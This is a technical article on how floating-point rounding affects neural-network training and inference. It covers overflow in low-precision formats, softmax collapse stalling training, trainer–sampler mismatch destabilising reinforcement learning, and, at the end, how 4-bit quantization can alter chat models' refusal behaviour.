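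A factor that is too large causes overflow. With a factor of 65,536, a gradient of 1 becomes infinite. Training programs therefore skip the update and reduce the factor when they find an infinite gradient, and raise the factor again after many steps without overflow.

BF16 rarely needs loss scaling because its smallest normal number is about 10⁻³⁸. TPUs replace values closer to zero than that with zero when converting to BF16, according to Google Cloud's *The bfloat16 numerical format*, but gradients that small hardly matter.

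### Range in 8-bit and 4-bit training

The largest value E4M3 can represent is 448, so 8-bit training depends even more on scaling. Training recipes usually multiply each array by its own factor before conversion so that its largest value fits the format, then undo the scaling. For gradients, many recipes use E5M2, whose range is close to FP16's.

Delayed scaling, one of the recipes in NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library, saves time by setting the scaling factor from the largest values in earlier steps. If the largest value so far was 10, the factor is 44.8. A new value of 15 is then scaled to 672, and the conversion saturates at 448. After the scaling is undone, the 15 has become 10, with no infinity or NaN to reveal the error.

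In the 4-bit formats, the block scale keeps a large value from becoming infinite, but it can also make smaller values in the same block round to zero. If an MXFP4 block contains 60,000, the conversion rule gives a scale of 8,192. The largest element MXFP4 can store is 6, so the 60,000 becomes 6 × 8,192 = 49,152, and every value in the block with a magnitude below 2,048 becomes zero. Normalizing the vector first doesn't help much, because it leaves the ratios between entries unchanged.

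### Why developers have to measure the values

Other models can overflow in FP16 too. Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention (PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference*, found that attention scores can overflow in Alibaba's Qwen2-7B and in Stable Video Diffusion, a video model. One cause is a query and key whose elementwise products nearly all have the same sign. If each vector has 128 entries of magnitude 23, the score is 67,712 when all the products are positive, which overflows, but typically only about 6,000 in magnitude when the signs are random.

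Once the size of the values is known, classical theory predicts these failures exactly. A result of 70,000 always overflows in FP16, so the prediction needs no worst-case bound or assumption about random errors. But the theory doesn't predict how large a trained network's values will be, and the function that the network computes doesn't determine their size either. Dividing everything that enters the residual stream by ten would leave the output practically the same in exact arithmetic, because normalization would cancel the change. In FP16, however, the original network could overflow while the rescaled one did not.

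Training and architecture both affect how large a model's activations get. Owen and colleagues rescaled the weights of a one-billion-parameter model during training and reduced its largest activation from 1,416 to 235, and its average benchmark accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.5%. *Massive activations* can also return after a redesign. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models with a separate, protected channel for their output rebuilt the large values inside it, but two other residual stream designs in *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) showed no significant massive activations. A developer who wants to run a new model in FP16 therefore has to record its largest activations on realistic inputs, including images and the usual first token.

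## Training that stalls because the loss rounds to zero

Training can also go wrong when every value is well within the format's range, because of one addition in the loss formula. Once a model assigns a high enough probability to the correct answer, the sum rounds to exactly 1, the loss becomes exactly zero, and part of the signal that drives learning disappears.

### The loss for a confident, correct answer

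Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models and other classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%, and it approaches zero but never reaches it as the probability gets closer to 100%.

The loss depends on the logits only through the margin m. If z is the logit of the right answer, then

m = z − log(sum of the exponentials of all the other logits)

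Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by eᶻ gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so

loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to each logit. For a wrong answer, the gradient is that answer's probability. For the right answer, it is its probability minus 1, which equals −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the right answer's logit rises and the others fall. The gradients add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

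### The margin at which the loss becomes zero

Once the program has subtracted the largest logit from all of them, the right answer contributes e⁰ = 1 to the softmax sum, and the wrong answers together contribute e⁻ᵐ. In a format with b significant bits, the gap above 1 is 2¹⁻ᵇ, and rounding to nearest absorbs anything smaller than half of it. So 1 + e⁻ᵐ becomes exactly 1 when e⁻ᵐ is less than 2⁻ᵇ, or

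m > b ln 2

Maaz (2026) derives this cutoff for BF16, FP32 and FP64 in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. The same formula gives the value for FP16.

| Format | Significant bits | Cutoff margin | Probability of the right answer at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| FP16 | 11 | 7.6 | 99.95% |
| FP32 | 24 | 16.6 | 99.999994% |
| FP64 | 53 | 36.7 | about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ |

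*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is right. The margin m is 18 − ln 2, or about 17.3, so e⁻ᵐ is 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, about half the smallest amount that changes 1 when added to it in FP32. The true loss is also 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, and the true gradients are −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the right answer and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each wrong one. The standard FP32 functions in JAX and its companion library Optax return zero for both the loss and the right answer's gradient.

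The gradients for the wrong answers are still correct, because the program computes e⁻¹⁸ as a separate number and FP32 can store numbers far smaller than that. The three gradients now add up to 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ instead of zero.

Every operation in this example satisfies the standard model. Rounding 1.00000003 to 1 is a relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁸, within FP32's unit roundoff. Accuracy is lost through cancellation, when the program subtracts 1 from the rounded probability. The loss itself is not very sensitive to rounding in the margin m. Its condition number with respect to m is about m, or 17 here, so an FP32 rounding error in m should change the loss by only one part in a million. A better formula can therefore give an accurate answer without more bits.

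Numerical analysts knew part of that formula. In *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) warned that 1 + x rounds to 1 when x is very small, which makes its logarithm zero. They recommended log1p, a library function that computes log(1 + x) directly from x, and this repairs the loss. They considered it safe to compute 1 + x for the softmax probabilities, because a small x hardly affects the result. Rounding a probability of 0.99999997 to 1 does hardly change it, but training uses the difference between the probability and 1, which the rounding reduces to zero.

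### Why learning stopped on small arithmetic tasks

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this failure softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* and showed that it can stop a network from learning. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. In their main task, the network adds two whole numbers below 113 and gives the remainder after division by 113. They usually trained on 40% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest.

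Without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, networks often memorized the training pairs and never learned the rule. With somewhat more training data, they began to improve on the test pairs but stopped when the loss on a large share of the training examples began to round to zero. This rounding began earlier with the softmax in FP32 than in FP64, and earlier still in FP16. With the smallest training set, it began before the network had made any progress on the test pairs, even in FP64.

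The timing alone doesn't prove that rounding was the cause, so Prieto and colleagues also deliberately set the right answers' gradients to zero, and learning stopped in much the same way. They then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly: x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. With this function, which they call StableMax, the networks learned the rule on three standard tasks without weight decay.

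The margins grow so large because a network that already answers every training example correctly can still reduce its loss by scaling up its logits. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a loss of 0.24, and logits of 4, 0 and 0 give 0.036, although the prediction is the same. After memorization, the gradients point largely in the direction that scales up the existing weights. Networks trained with an optimizer that removed this part of the gradient generalized without the usual delay. Weight decay also counteracts this growth, which would explain why grokking had seemed to require it.

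### How Adam turns missing gradients into loss spikes

In other runs, the loss stays near zero for long periods, jumps suddenly, and falls again, over and over. Thilak and Littwin (2022) described this pattern in *The Slingshot Mechanism* and noted that no optimization theory they knew of explained it.

The explanation involves Adam, the optimizer that most deep learning uses. For each weight, Adam keeps a moving average of the gradient and a slower moving average of its square. The size of each step is roughly

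learning rate × average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

where ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. The division makes the step depend on how large a gradient is compared with recent ones, so even very small gradients can produce steps of ordinary size.

Once all the examples in a batch are above the cutoff, the gradients for the correct answers are zero and those for the wrong answers are tiny, so Adam's divisor shrinks. Eventually, weight decay or the remaining wrong-answer gradients pull a few examples back below the cutoff. Their correct-answer gradients then jump from zero to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in FP32. Dividing these by Adam's shrunken divisor produces a step large enough to ruin the predictions.

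*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces how some examples fall back below the cutoff. The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector per answer, and it multiplies each by the features, the vector that the rest of the network computes from the input. If the gradients of the logits add up to zero, the average of these weight vectors never moves. After the collapse, the gradients no longer add up to zero, so the average weight vector drifts in the direction opposite to the average feature vector. The features then drift the opposite way from the weights, which makes the weights drift faster, and both drifts grow exponentially. Eventually, the margins of some examples shrink below the cutoff.

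Several experiments support this account. Computing only the loss in FP64, with the weights still in FP32, removed the spikes. Subtracting the mean from the logit gradients, so that they sum to zero again, also removed them. Clamping the logits to prevent the exponentials from underflowing did not help, so underflow was not the cause.

Liu and colleagues also estimated the size of the jump. With a learning rate of 0.001, an average gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike and a returning gradient of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, Adam's formula gives a step of 4 × 10⁻⁴, which matches the steps they observed at the spike. But the formula gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the earlier gradient, while the steps before the spike were about 10⁻⁵, so the estimate explains the size of the spike better than it explains the increase from the earlier steps.

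Barron and colleagues removed the fault by writing a cross-entropy that computes the right answer's gradient as −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Because e⁻ᵐ stays in the numerator, the gradient remains accurate even when the denominator rounds to 1, until e⁻ᵐ itself underflows at a margin m of about 88.

They trained a small network without weight decay to compute the remainder when a² + b² is divided by 97. With the standard loss in FP32, test accuracy rose to 61%. Then, around step 1,250, the margin reached 16.6 and a spike cut accuracy to 23%. With the repaired loss, accuracy followed the same path to 61%, then rose smoothly to 85%. This run used an ε of 10⁻¹⁶, far below the default, which leaves little to limit Adam's step when the divisor gets close to zero.

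Spikes also appear at the default ε of 10⁻⁸. When Barron and colleagues used weight decay, the margin stopped growing near log(1/ε), where weight decay balances Adam's shrinking steps. At the default ε, that point is 18.4, above the FP32 cutoff of 16.6, so the standard loss hits the cutoff just before training would have settled. At an ε of 10⁻⁷, it is 16.1, and training settles without spikes. The table shows average results at the default ε for addition modulo 31.

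| Format of the loss | Standard loss: test accuracy | Standard loss: final margin | Repaired loss: test accuracy | Repaired loss: final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 93.3% | 5.1 | 100.0% | 17.9 |
| FP32 | 94.3% | 13.0 | 100.0% | 17.9 |
| FP64 | 100.0% | 17.9 | 100.0% | 17.9 |

The averages come from three to five runs, and the two lower accuracies have standard deviations of 7.4 and 5.4 points, so the size of the accuracy drop is uncertain. The final margins are clearer evidence of the stall, because with the standard loss in BF16 they stopped close to the cutoff.

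The two earlier remedies did worse in the same comparison. Subtracting the average gradient stopped the spikes, but it restores only a small share of the correct class's missing gradient. Test accuracy was below 50% at an ε of 10⁻¹² or less. StableMax reached 96% to 97% in FP32, with margins in the thousands.

Classical analysis can predict the rounding error exactly and show how to fix it, but it can't predict how the error affects training. Liu and colleagues trained five types of image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Four had spikes in all 20 of their runs, and the fifth, ResNet18, had none. They think ResNet18 learned fast enough to avoid the feedback.

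The spikes sometimes help. In a task that involved division, test accuracy jumped with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Barron and colleagues propose an explanation for networks that normalize their features before the last layer and use no weight decay. In their account, a spike makes the weights larger, normalization cancels the effect on the output, and later steps become smaller relative to the weights, as they would under a planned reduction of the learning rate. A rounding error bound covers one evaluation of the loss, but these outcomes depend on thousands of updates, each starting from weights that earlier errors have changed.

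### Cancellation when one model learns from another

Barron and colleagues found a second fault in distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. The gradient for each logit is q − p, the student's probability minus the teacher's. Standard programs round the two probabilities separately before subtracting them. When the models nearly agree, the subtraction cancels most of the correct digits.

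The gradient can be wrong even when the two models are identical, because standard code computes p with the softmax formula but q as the exponential of a logarithm, and the two methods round differently. In exact arithmetic, p and q would be equal.

In one example, the teacher's logits were 2, 1 and 0, and the student's first two logits differed from the teacher's by about 10⁻⁷. The exact gradient for the second logit was 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, but the standard FP32 code returned 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. It also gave the third logit's gradient the wrong sign.

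The repair starts from the differences between the logits, before softmax has rounded anything. If δ is the student's logit minus the teacher's for one answer, then

log(q/p) = δ − log(sum of p·e^δ over all answers)

If s is this logarithm, the gradient q − p equals p(eˢ − 1). The library function expm1 computes eˢ − 1 accurately for small s, as log1p does for log(1 + x) when x is small. If the models are identical, every δ is zero and so is the gradient.

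Barron and colleagues started a student as an exact copy of its teacher and trained it for 2,000 steps, during which it should not have changed. With the standard loss in BF16, the leftover gradients were about 10⁻³, and Adam turned them into steps that moved the student away from the teacher and lowered its test accuracy. In FP32 the gradients were about 10⁻⁸, which made KL divergence rise briefly before settling near 10⁻⁶. With the repaired loss, the student did not move in any format. Students rarely start this close to their teachers, so this experiment is a worst case.

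### Why a zero loss looks like success

A training loss of exactly zero rarely looks suspicious because low loss is the goal of training. After memorization, training accuracy is 100% and gradients should be tiny. The total gradient also isn't exactly zero, because gradients from the wrong answers remain. A flat test score looks like ordinary overfitting, where a network memorizes its examples without learning the rule. The spikes are easy to see, but Thilak and Littwin interpreted them as a useful property of optimizers such as Adam.

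Simple checks can detect both faults. Cross-entropy is never zero in exact arithmetic, so a program can count the examples whose computed loss is zero. Maaz used property-based testing, which generates random inputs and checks whether a mathematical rule holds. The two rules were that the gradients of each softmax output must add up to zero and that a student identical to its teacher must have a zero gradient. PyTorch broke both. Logits of 0 and 37 broke the first rule in FP64, where the cutoff is 36.7, and logits of 0 and 1 broke the second.

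These tests also caught an error in the repair. The code that Barron and colleagues first published returned NaN gradients when all the logits but one were effectively minus infinity. This is normal in attention, because the first token of a text can attend only to itself. The code computed log(1 + S) from log S, which is minus infinity when S is zero, and the gradient calculation can't handle that. Computing log1p(S) directly avoids the problem. Barron and colleagues have corrected the paper, and they say the error probably came from an AI agent that simplified the code for publication. Their experiments used different code.

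### What happens in language models

There is little evidence that softmax collapse harms large language models. Liu and colleagues trained a GPT-style model with 110 million parameters in BF16, computing the loss in FP32. About 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Many of these tokens were almost certain from the context, such as the "org" in "example.org".

Computing the loss in FP64 did not make this model more stable. After 100,000 steps, its average logit was 498, compared with 183 when the loss was computed in FP32. Liu and colleagues suggest that common words raise the logits for reasons unrelated to rounding, and that the drift from softmax collapse partly offsets this increase, but they did not test that explanation separately.

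Much larger models collapse more often during reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers based on how good they are. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Between 30% and 40% of the tokens lost their gradient in this way, often formatting marks or programming syntax. Recomputing the affected terms in FP64 repaired the gradients but made much less difference than their other changes to numerical precision.

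The conditions for a spike don't arise when training on ordinary text because it always contains uncertain tokens, whose gradients keep Adam's divisor large. At the FP32 cutoff, each missing gradient is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A single token that the model predicts with 50% probability has a gradient of 0.5, about as large as 8 million of the missing gradients combined. Liu and colleagues also saw no spikes in an image network trained on batches of 256 pictures, even though about half of the examples had zero loss after a million steps. The logits still grew faster than they did when the researchers removed the drift.

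This reasoning depends on computing the loss in FP32. In BF16, the loss rounds to zero at a probability of about 99.6%, which is common for predictable tokens, and each missing gradient can be as large as 0.004. Barron and colleagues tested BF16 losses only on small arithmetic tasks. Liu and colleagues warn that the risk grows as training moves to 8-bit and 4-bit formats. In E4M3, by the same formula, the cutoff is a margin of 2.8, which corresponds to a probability of only 94%.

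## Reinforcement learning when training and sampling round differently

In reinforcement learning, small rounding differences between the training and sampling programs can cause trouble even when each program is accurate enough on its own.

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model that has already learned from ordinary text. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker grades them, and training makes the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely. A run repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

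Most developers split reinforcement learning between two programs. The sampler, often vLLM or SGLang, writes the answers one token at a time. The trainer processes each finished answer in a single pass, computes the probability of every token in it, and updates the weights, which the sampler then loads. In exact arithmetic, both programs would assign the same probability to every token. But they use different kernels, add numbers in different orders, and round intermediate results at different points, so their probabilities can differ.

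Suppose an intermediate result is exactly 1.0115 and the next step multiplies it by 1.75. One program rounds the intermediate result to 1.0078 in BF16, multiplies, and rounds the product to 1.7656. The other keeps the intermediate result in FP32 and rounds only the product to BF16, which gives 1.7734. The exact product is 1.7701, so both results are within BF16's unit roundoff, but they differ by 0.4%.

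### How a rounding difference enters the update

The update formula assumes that answers are sampled from the same probabilities the trainer computes. Suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B, and both earn a reward of 1. The trainer gives each a probability of 50%, but the sampler produces A 51% of the time. Training pushes up the probability of every rewarded answer. The pushes should cancel, but A gets more of them, so its probability drifts upward even though both answers earn the same reward. Most programs subtract the average reward first, which stops the drift in this simple case but doesn't remove the bias in general.

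The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each update by π/μ, where π is the trainer's probability for the answer and μ is the sampler's. In the example, A's share becomes 51% × 50/51 and B's becomes 49% × 50/49, so both are 50% again.

For a single token, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio as

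π/μ = π + (1 − π)e^ε

where ε is the trainer's margin for the token minus the sampler's. The margin is the same quantity as in the cross-entropy loss. If ε is 0.125, the ratio is 1.07 for a token with a probability of 50% and 1.001 for a token at 99%.

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so the differences between the log-probabilities add up. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ by 0.0122 at every token. If the signs are random, the sum over 1,000 tokens is typically 0.0122 × √1,000, or 0.39, which makes the ratio wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Over 10,000 tokens the factor is about 3.4. If all 1,000 differences had the same sign, they would add up to 12.2, and the ratio would be wrong by a factor of about 200,000. The sum grows with √n when the signs are random and with n when they are the same, as in the bounds for long sums.

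### The Thinking Machines run

Thinking Machines Lab compared three ways of handling the mismatch. In each run, it trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens.

Without any correction, the loss and the KL divergence between sampler and trainer both spiked around step 318, and the reward collapsed. With importance weighting, training went smoothly, and the divergence stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. Training was also smooth when batch-invariant kernels and a matching trainer made the sampler's and trainer's probabilities identical bit for bit, which kept the divergence at zero.

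A divergence of 0.001 is about the difference between a 51%/49% split over two outcomes and a 49%/51% split. Training tolerated a disagreement of that size as long as the update accounted for it.

### Replacing BF16 with FP16

Qi and colleagues estimate that the usual versions of importance weighting add about 25% to the computation needed for training, because the trainer has to process each answer an extra time. The weighting also optimizes the model for the trainer's arithmetic, although users will get answers computed with the sampler's. Qi and colleagues proposed running the trainer and the sampler in FP16 instead, since its unit roundoff is one eighth of BF16's.

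The main test used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and 1,460 problems from the MATH dataset that the model had solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. A sound method should therefore be able to reach nearly 100% accuracy on them.

In BF16, a common method called GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same problem, peaked at 73% accuracy in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Weighting each token by the ratio of its training probability to its sampling probability, with a cap on the ratio, raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. Weighting whole answers instead and discarding those with a ratio above 3 kept training stable, but learning was slow and accuracy never passed 95%. In FP16, accuracy reached 99%, and plain importance weighting did better than every BF16 method. On AIME 2024, FP16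 scored 39%, compared with 34% for the stable BF16 method.

Two other models were also stable in FP16 but not in BF16. OctoThinker-3B, which derives from Meta's Llama, became unstable in BF16 after about 150 steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which only a small add-on to the weights was trained, collapsed after about 600 steps.

FP16 needs loss scaling, and when training runs on many GPUs, they all have to check for overflow and synchronize the scaling factor before each update. Qi and colleagues argue that FP16's narrow range matters less during reinforcement learning because earlier training has already settled how large the model's values are. But in several Gemma models, those values don't fit in FP16's range.

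Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026), engineers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, repeated the comparison on Qwen3-4B in *Relax*. They report that the average absolute difference between the trainer's and sampler's log-probabilities fell from 0.0122 in BF16 to 0.0016 in FP16, a factor of 7.7, which is close to the factor of 8 expected from the unit roundoffs. Qi and colleagues had measured a larger reduction, about 24-fold, over whole answers.

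The benefit for training was smaller in the Qwen3-4B runs. The average reward became positive after about 15 steps in FP16 and 30 in BF16, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03, and the BF16 run did not collapse. Petrenko and colleagues also found that FP16 greatly reduced the mismatch in Qwen3-8B. Training improved when they combined FP16 with another precision fix, so the improvement can't be attributed to FP16 alone.

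### How much of the collapse rounding explains

Qi and colleagues call floating-point precision the root cause of the mismatch. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that a numerical difference alone can ruin training. They built a sampler called VeXact, which uses the trainer's model code and batch-invariant kernels, so its probabilities match the trainer's exactly. They compared it with vLLM using a simple learning method that has no other safeguards against the mismatch.

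With vLLM, the training reward of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B was also much more stable with VeXact. In further tests with GRPO, this held for three random seeds and a Llama model.

But a more precise format doesn't always prevent collapse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems and found that training collapsed in FP16 much as it did in BF16. In BF16, the mismatch began to grow at about step 300, when accuracy fell. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small without changing the number format.

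They also found an early warning, which was that the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. Their bound on the error in the gradient grows with the square of the answer's length, T, because each token adds a small difference in probability, and by token t the text so far may already have drifted by an amount proportional to t. Adding this up over all the tokens gives T², so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. Halving the learning rate at regular intervals, timed by when the answers grew, kept training stable in both formats.

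These results make sense if rounding creates the initial difference and training changes how much the network amplifies it. The number format fixes the unit roundoff, but the condition number depends on the weights, which change at every step. Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before each collapse, until one program gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave them a probability near 0, though both used the same weights. FP16 makes the initial difference smaller, and a lower learning rate limits how far the weights move. Zhang, Li and colleagues suspect that training moves the weights into regions that amplify rounding, but they did not test this directly.

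Where the two programs round also matters. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) trained in BF16 throughout and switched compilation on or off in each program. Compilation merges several operations into one kernel, which can keep intermediate results in FP32. Without it, each operation stores its result in BF16. Training was stable when both programs used compilation or neither did, and it collapsed when only one did.

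Ke and colleagues then left the sampler alone and changed the trainer's rounding in one place, the step that rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Keeping this step's intermediate results in FP32, as the sampler did, prevented collapse in all four Qwen models they tested and added at most about 2% to the trainer's computing time. It hardly changed the average mismatch, as the KL divergences at fixed weights show:

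| Model | Default trainer (collapsed) | Matching rotation step (stable) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 0.00051 | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00074 | 0.00072 | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.00038 | 0.00034 | 9% |

Extra precision sometimes made the mismatch worse. When the trainer kept FP32 intermediate results in only part of the feedforward layers, the divergence rose slightly in both Qwen3 models. Qi and colleagues had found that with a BF16 trainer, a more precise sampler always helped, and an FP32 sampler prevented collapse completely but was nearly three times slower. In the compilation experiment, by contrast, a sampler that rounded more often worked better because it rounded in the same places as the trainer. Ke and colleagues tested only mathematics problems and one family of models, so a different step may matter for other tasks or models.

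### When a rounding difference changes the experts

A mixture-of-experts model has many feedforward networks, called experts, in each layer. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. As with choosing the top token, a tiny error can change the choice only when two scores are nearly tied, and the token then goes through different weights. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on a training program, notes that this can happen independently at every layer and for every token.

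Yu and colleagues measured the effect by comparing vLLM with Hugging Face Transformers, a common library of model code. They compared the log-probabilities of up to 256 likely tokens at each of 6,000 positions. In Qwen1.5-14B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, the log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 for 0.003% of the tokens, and by at most 1.0. In Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which is one, they differed by more than 0.5 for 9.9% of the tokens, and by as much as 10.5.

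The programs chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the model's 24 layers, and they agreed on all the layers at only 8% of positions. Differences above 0.5 were four times as common where the programs disagreed on at least seven layers as where they agreed on all 24. Even with full agreement, 4.5% of the tokens differed by more than 0.5. This may be because the programs chose different experts for earlier tokens, whose results later tokens use. Yu and colleagues describe routing as a major amplifier of the mismatch but not its only source.

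Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, go further and call routing differences the primary source of instability in these models. Their remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, records which experts the sampler used and makes the trainer use the same ones. For a model with 48 layers that uses 8 experts per token, the records for a 10,000-token answer take up about 15 megabytes.

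Zhang, Ning and colleagues found that replay cut the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B but did not change the reward curves. The runs without replay did not collapse, so a large routing mismatch doesn't always do visible harm. Qi and colleagues got more stable training and higher accuracy from the same type of model by switching to FP16, without replay.

Importance weighting is also harder for mixture-of-experts models because a few tokens can get enormous weights. In one model, after reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues found that e^ε averaged 7.07 but its square averaged 9.2 million. They proposed a cap on the weights that gets tighter as the token's probability approaches 1. In the first version, the cap for very confident tokens was closer to 1 than the stored log-probabilities could resolve, so rounding errors could trigger it. Average accuracy on mathematics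 tests was 29.0% with this version and 34.8% after they stopped the cap from getting that close to 1.

### Why both programs pass their tests

A benchmark runs only the sampler, so it can't detect a disagreement with the trainer. Before any reinforcement learning, Qi and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on two sets of competition problems, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. They sampled 32 answers per problem, with a limit of 8,000 or 32,000 tokens.

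| Format | AMC, 8,000 tokens | AIME, 8,000 tokens | AMC, 32,000 tokens | AIME, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 50.4% | 22.6% | 62.4% | 29.9% |
| FP16 | 50.6% | 20.1% | 63.1% | 30.9% |
| FP32 | 51.5% | 22.3% | 62.4% | 28.4% |

No format was best on every test. BF16 is accurate enough for answering questions, but a developer could not tell from these scores that training in BF16 might collapse.

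Developers often monitor a KL divergence that doesn't measure the mismatch between trainer and sampler. GRPO limits each update by comparing the trainer's new probabilities with its old ones. If the trainer computes both, the comparison leaves out the sampler's probabilities. Zhong and colleagues found that this divergence stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps of a run with Qwen3-1.7B, while the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40.

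Using the sampler's recorded probabilities as the old probabilities made the divergence visible, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. Zhong and colleagues think this was because the gradients were still computed with the trainer's arithmetic, so an update that improved the model in the trainer did not always improve it in the sampler. In the first ten steps of another test, 17.3% of the token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for the reward received, compared with none when the trainer and sampler used identical arithmetic.

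An early collapse can also look like the result of a poorly chosen learning rate or a flawed reward, both common problems in reinforcement learning. A more direct test is to load the same weights into both programs, give the trainer the sampler's answers, and compare the probabilities the two assign to each token. Averages can hide the problem here too. In the runs with Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference in log-probability was small, but some tokens differed by nearly 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

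Even directly comparing the trainer with the sampler doesn't give a single threshold for stable training. In experiments by Ke and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B trained stably with a KL divergence of 0.00072 between trainer and sampler, while Qwen3-8B-Base collapsed with a lower divergence of 0.00038.

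## Refusals that change when weights are rounded to four bits

Developers usually test a chat model in BF16, but people who run it on a laptop or phone mostly use a copy with about four bits per weight, which someone else may have made. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, notes that the original's safety evaluation is carried over to the copy and that people rarely repeat the tests. Those tests often check whether the model refuses harmful requests, as chat models are trained to do. Rounding the weights can change how often it refuses, even if the copy still scores well on ordinary benchmarks.

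### How a group of weights shares a scale

A build is one stored version of a model, in one format and made by one conversion method. Many 4-bit builds store integers. In the simplest scheme, affine quantization, the conversion program splits each weight matrix into groups of, for example, 64 weights. Four bits can distinguish 16 levels, so the program spaces 16 levels evenly from the group's smallest weight, m, to its largest. If the step between levels is s, a weight w becomes the integer

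q = round((w − m) / s)

and the model later uses m + qs in place of w. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.06 to 0.09, so the step is 0.01. A weight of 0.0237 lies 8.37 steps above the bottom. The program stores 8, and the model uses 0.02. If a single outlier raises the top of the range to 0.69, the step grows to 0.05 and the same weight becomes 0.04.

The program also has to store m and s for each group. At 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight in a group of 64, for a total of 4.5 bits, and one bit per weight in a group of 32.

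Rounding can shift a weight by up to half a step, however small the weight is. A weight much smaller than the step can therefore change by more than 100%, so the unit roundoff, which limits relative error, doesn't apply here. The floating-point formats MXFP4 and NVFP4 have a similar weakness when a block contains one large value.

AWQ and GPTQ also store integers, but they use sample text to choose them. AWQ better protects the weights that matter most for the activations. GPTQ rounds weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its popular Q4_K_M recipe mixes precisions and averages about 5 bits per weight.

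Integer and floating-point formats both replace the weights W with W + E, where E is a fixed matrix of rounding errors, so either can be used to study the effects of rounding. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, checked this by adding the errors of two 4-bit affine builds to the original BF16 weights and running the results as ordinary BF16 models. Their first tokens matched those of the real 4-bit builds on at least 99.5% of 200 prompts. Measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries, the typical E was about 9% as large as W in the affine builds and 12% in MXFP4.

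### Answers that change while accuracy holds

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared 16-bit models with copies made by six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most two points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

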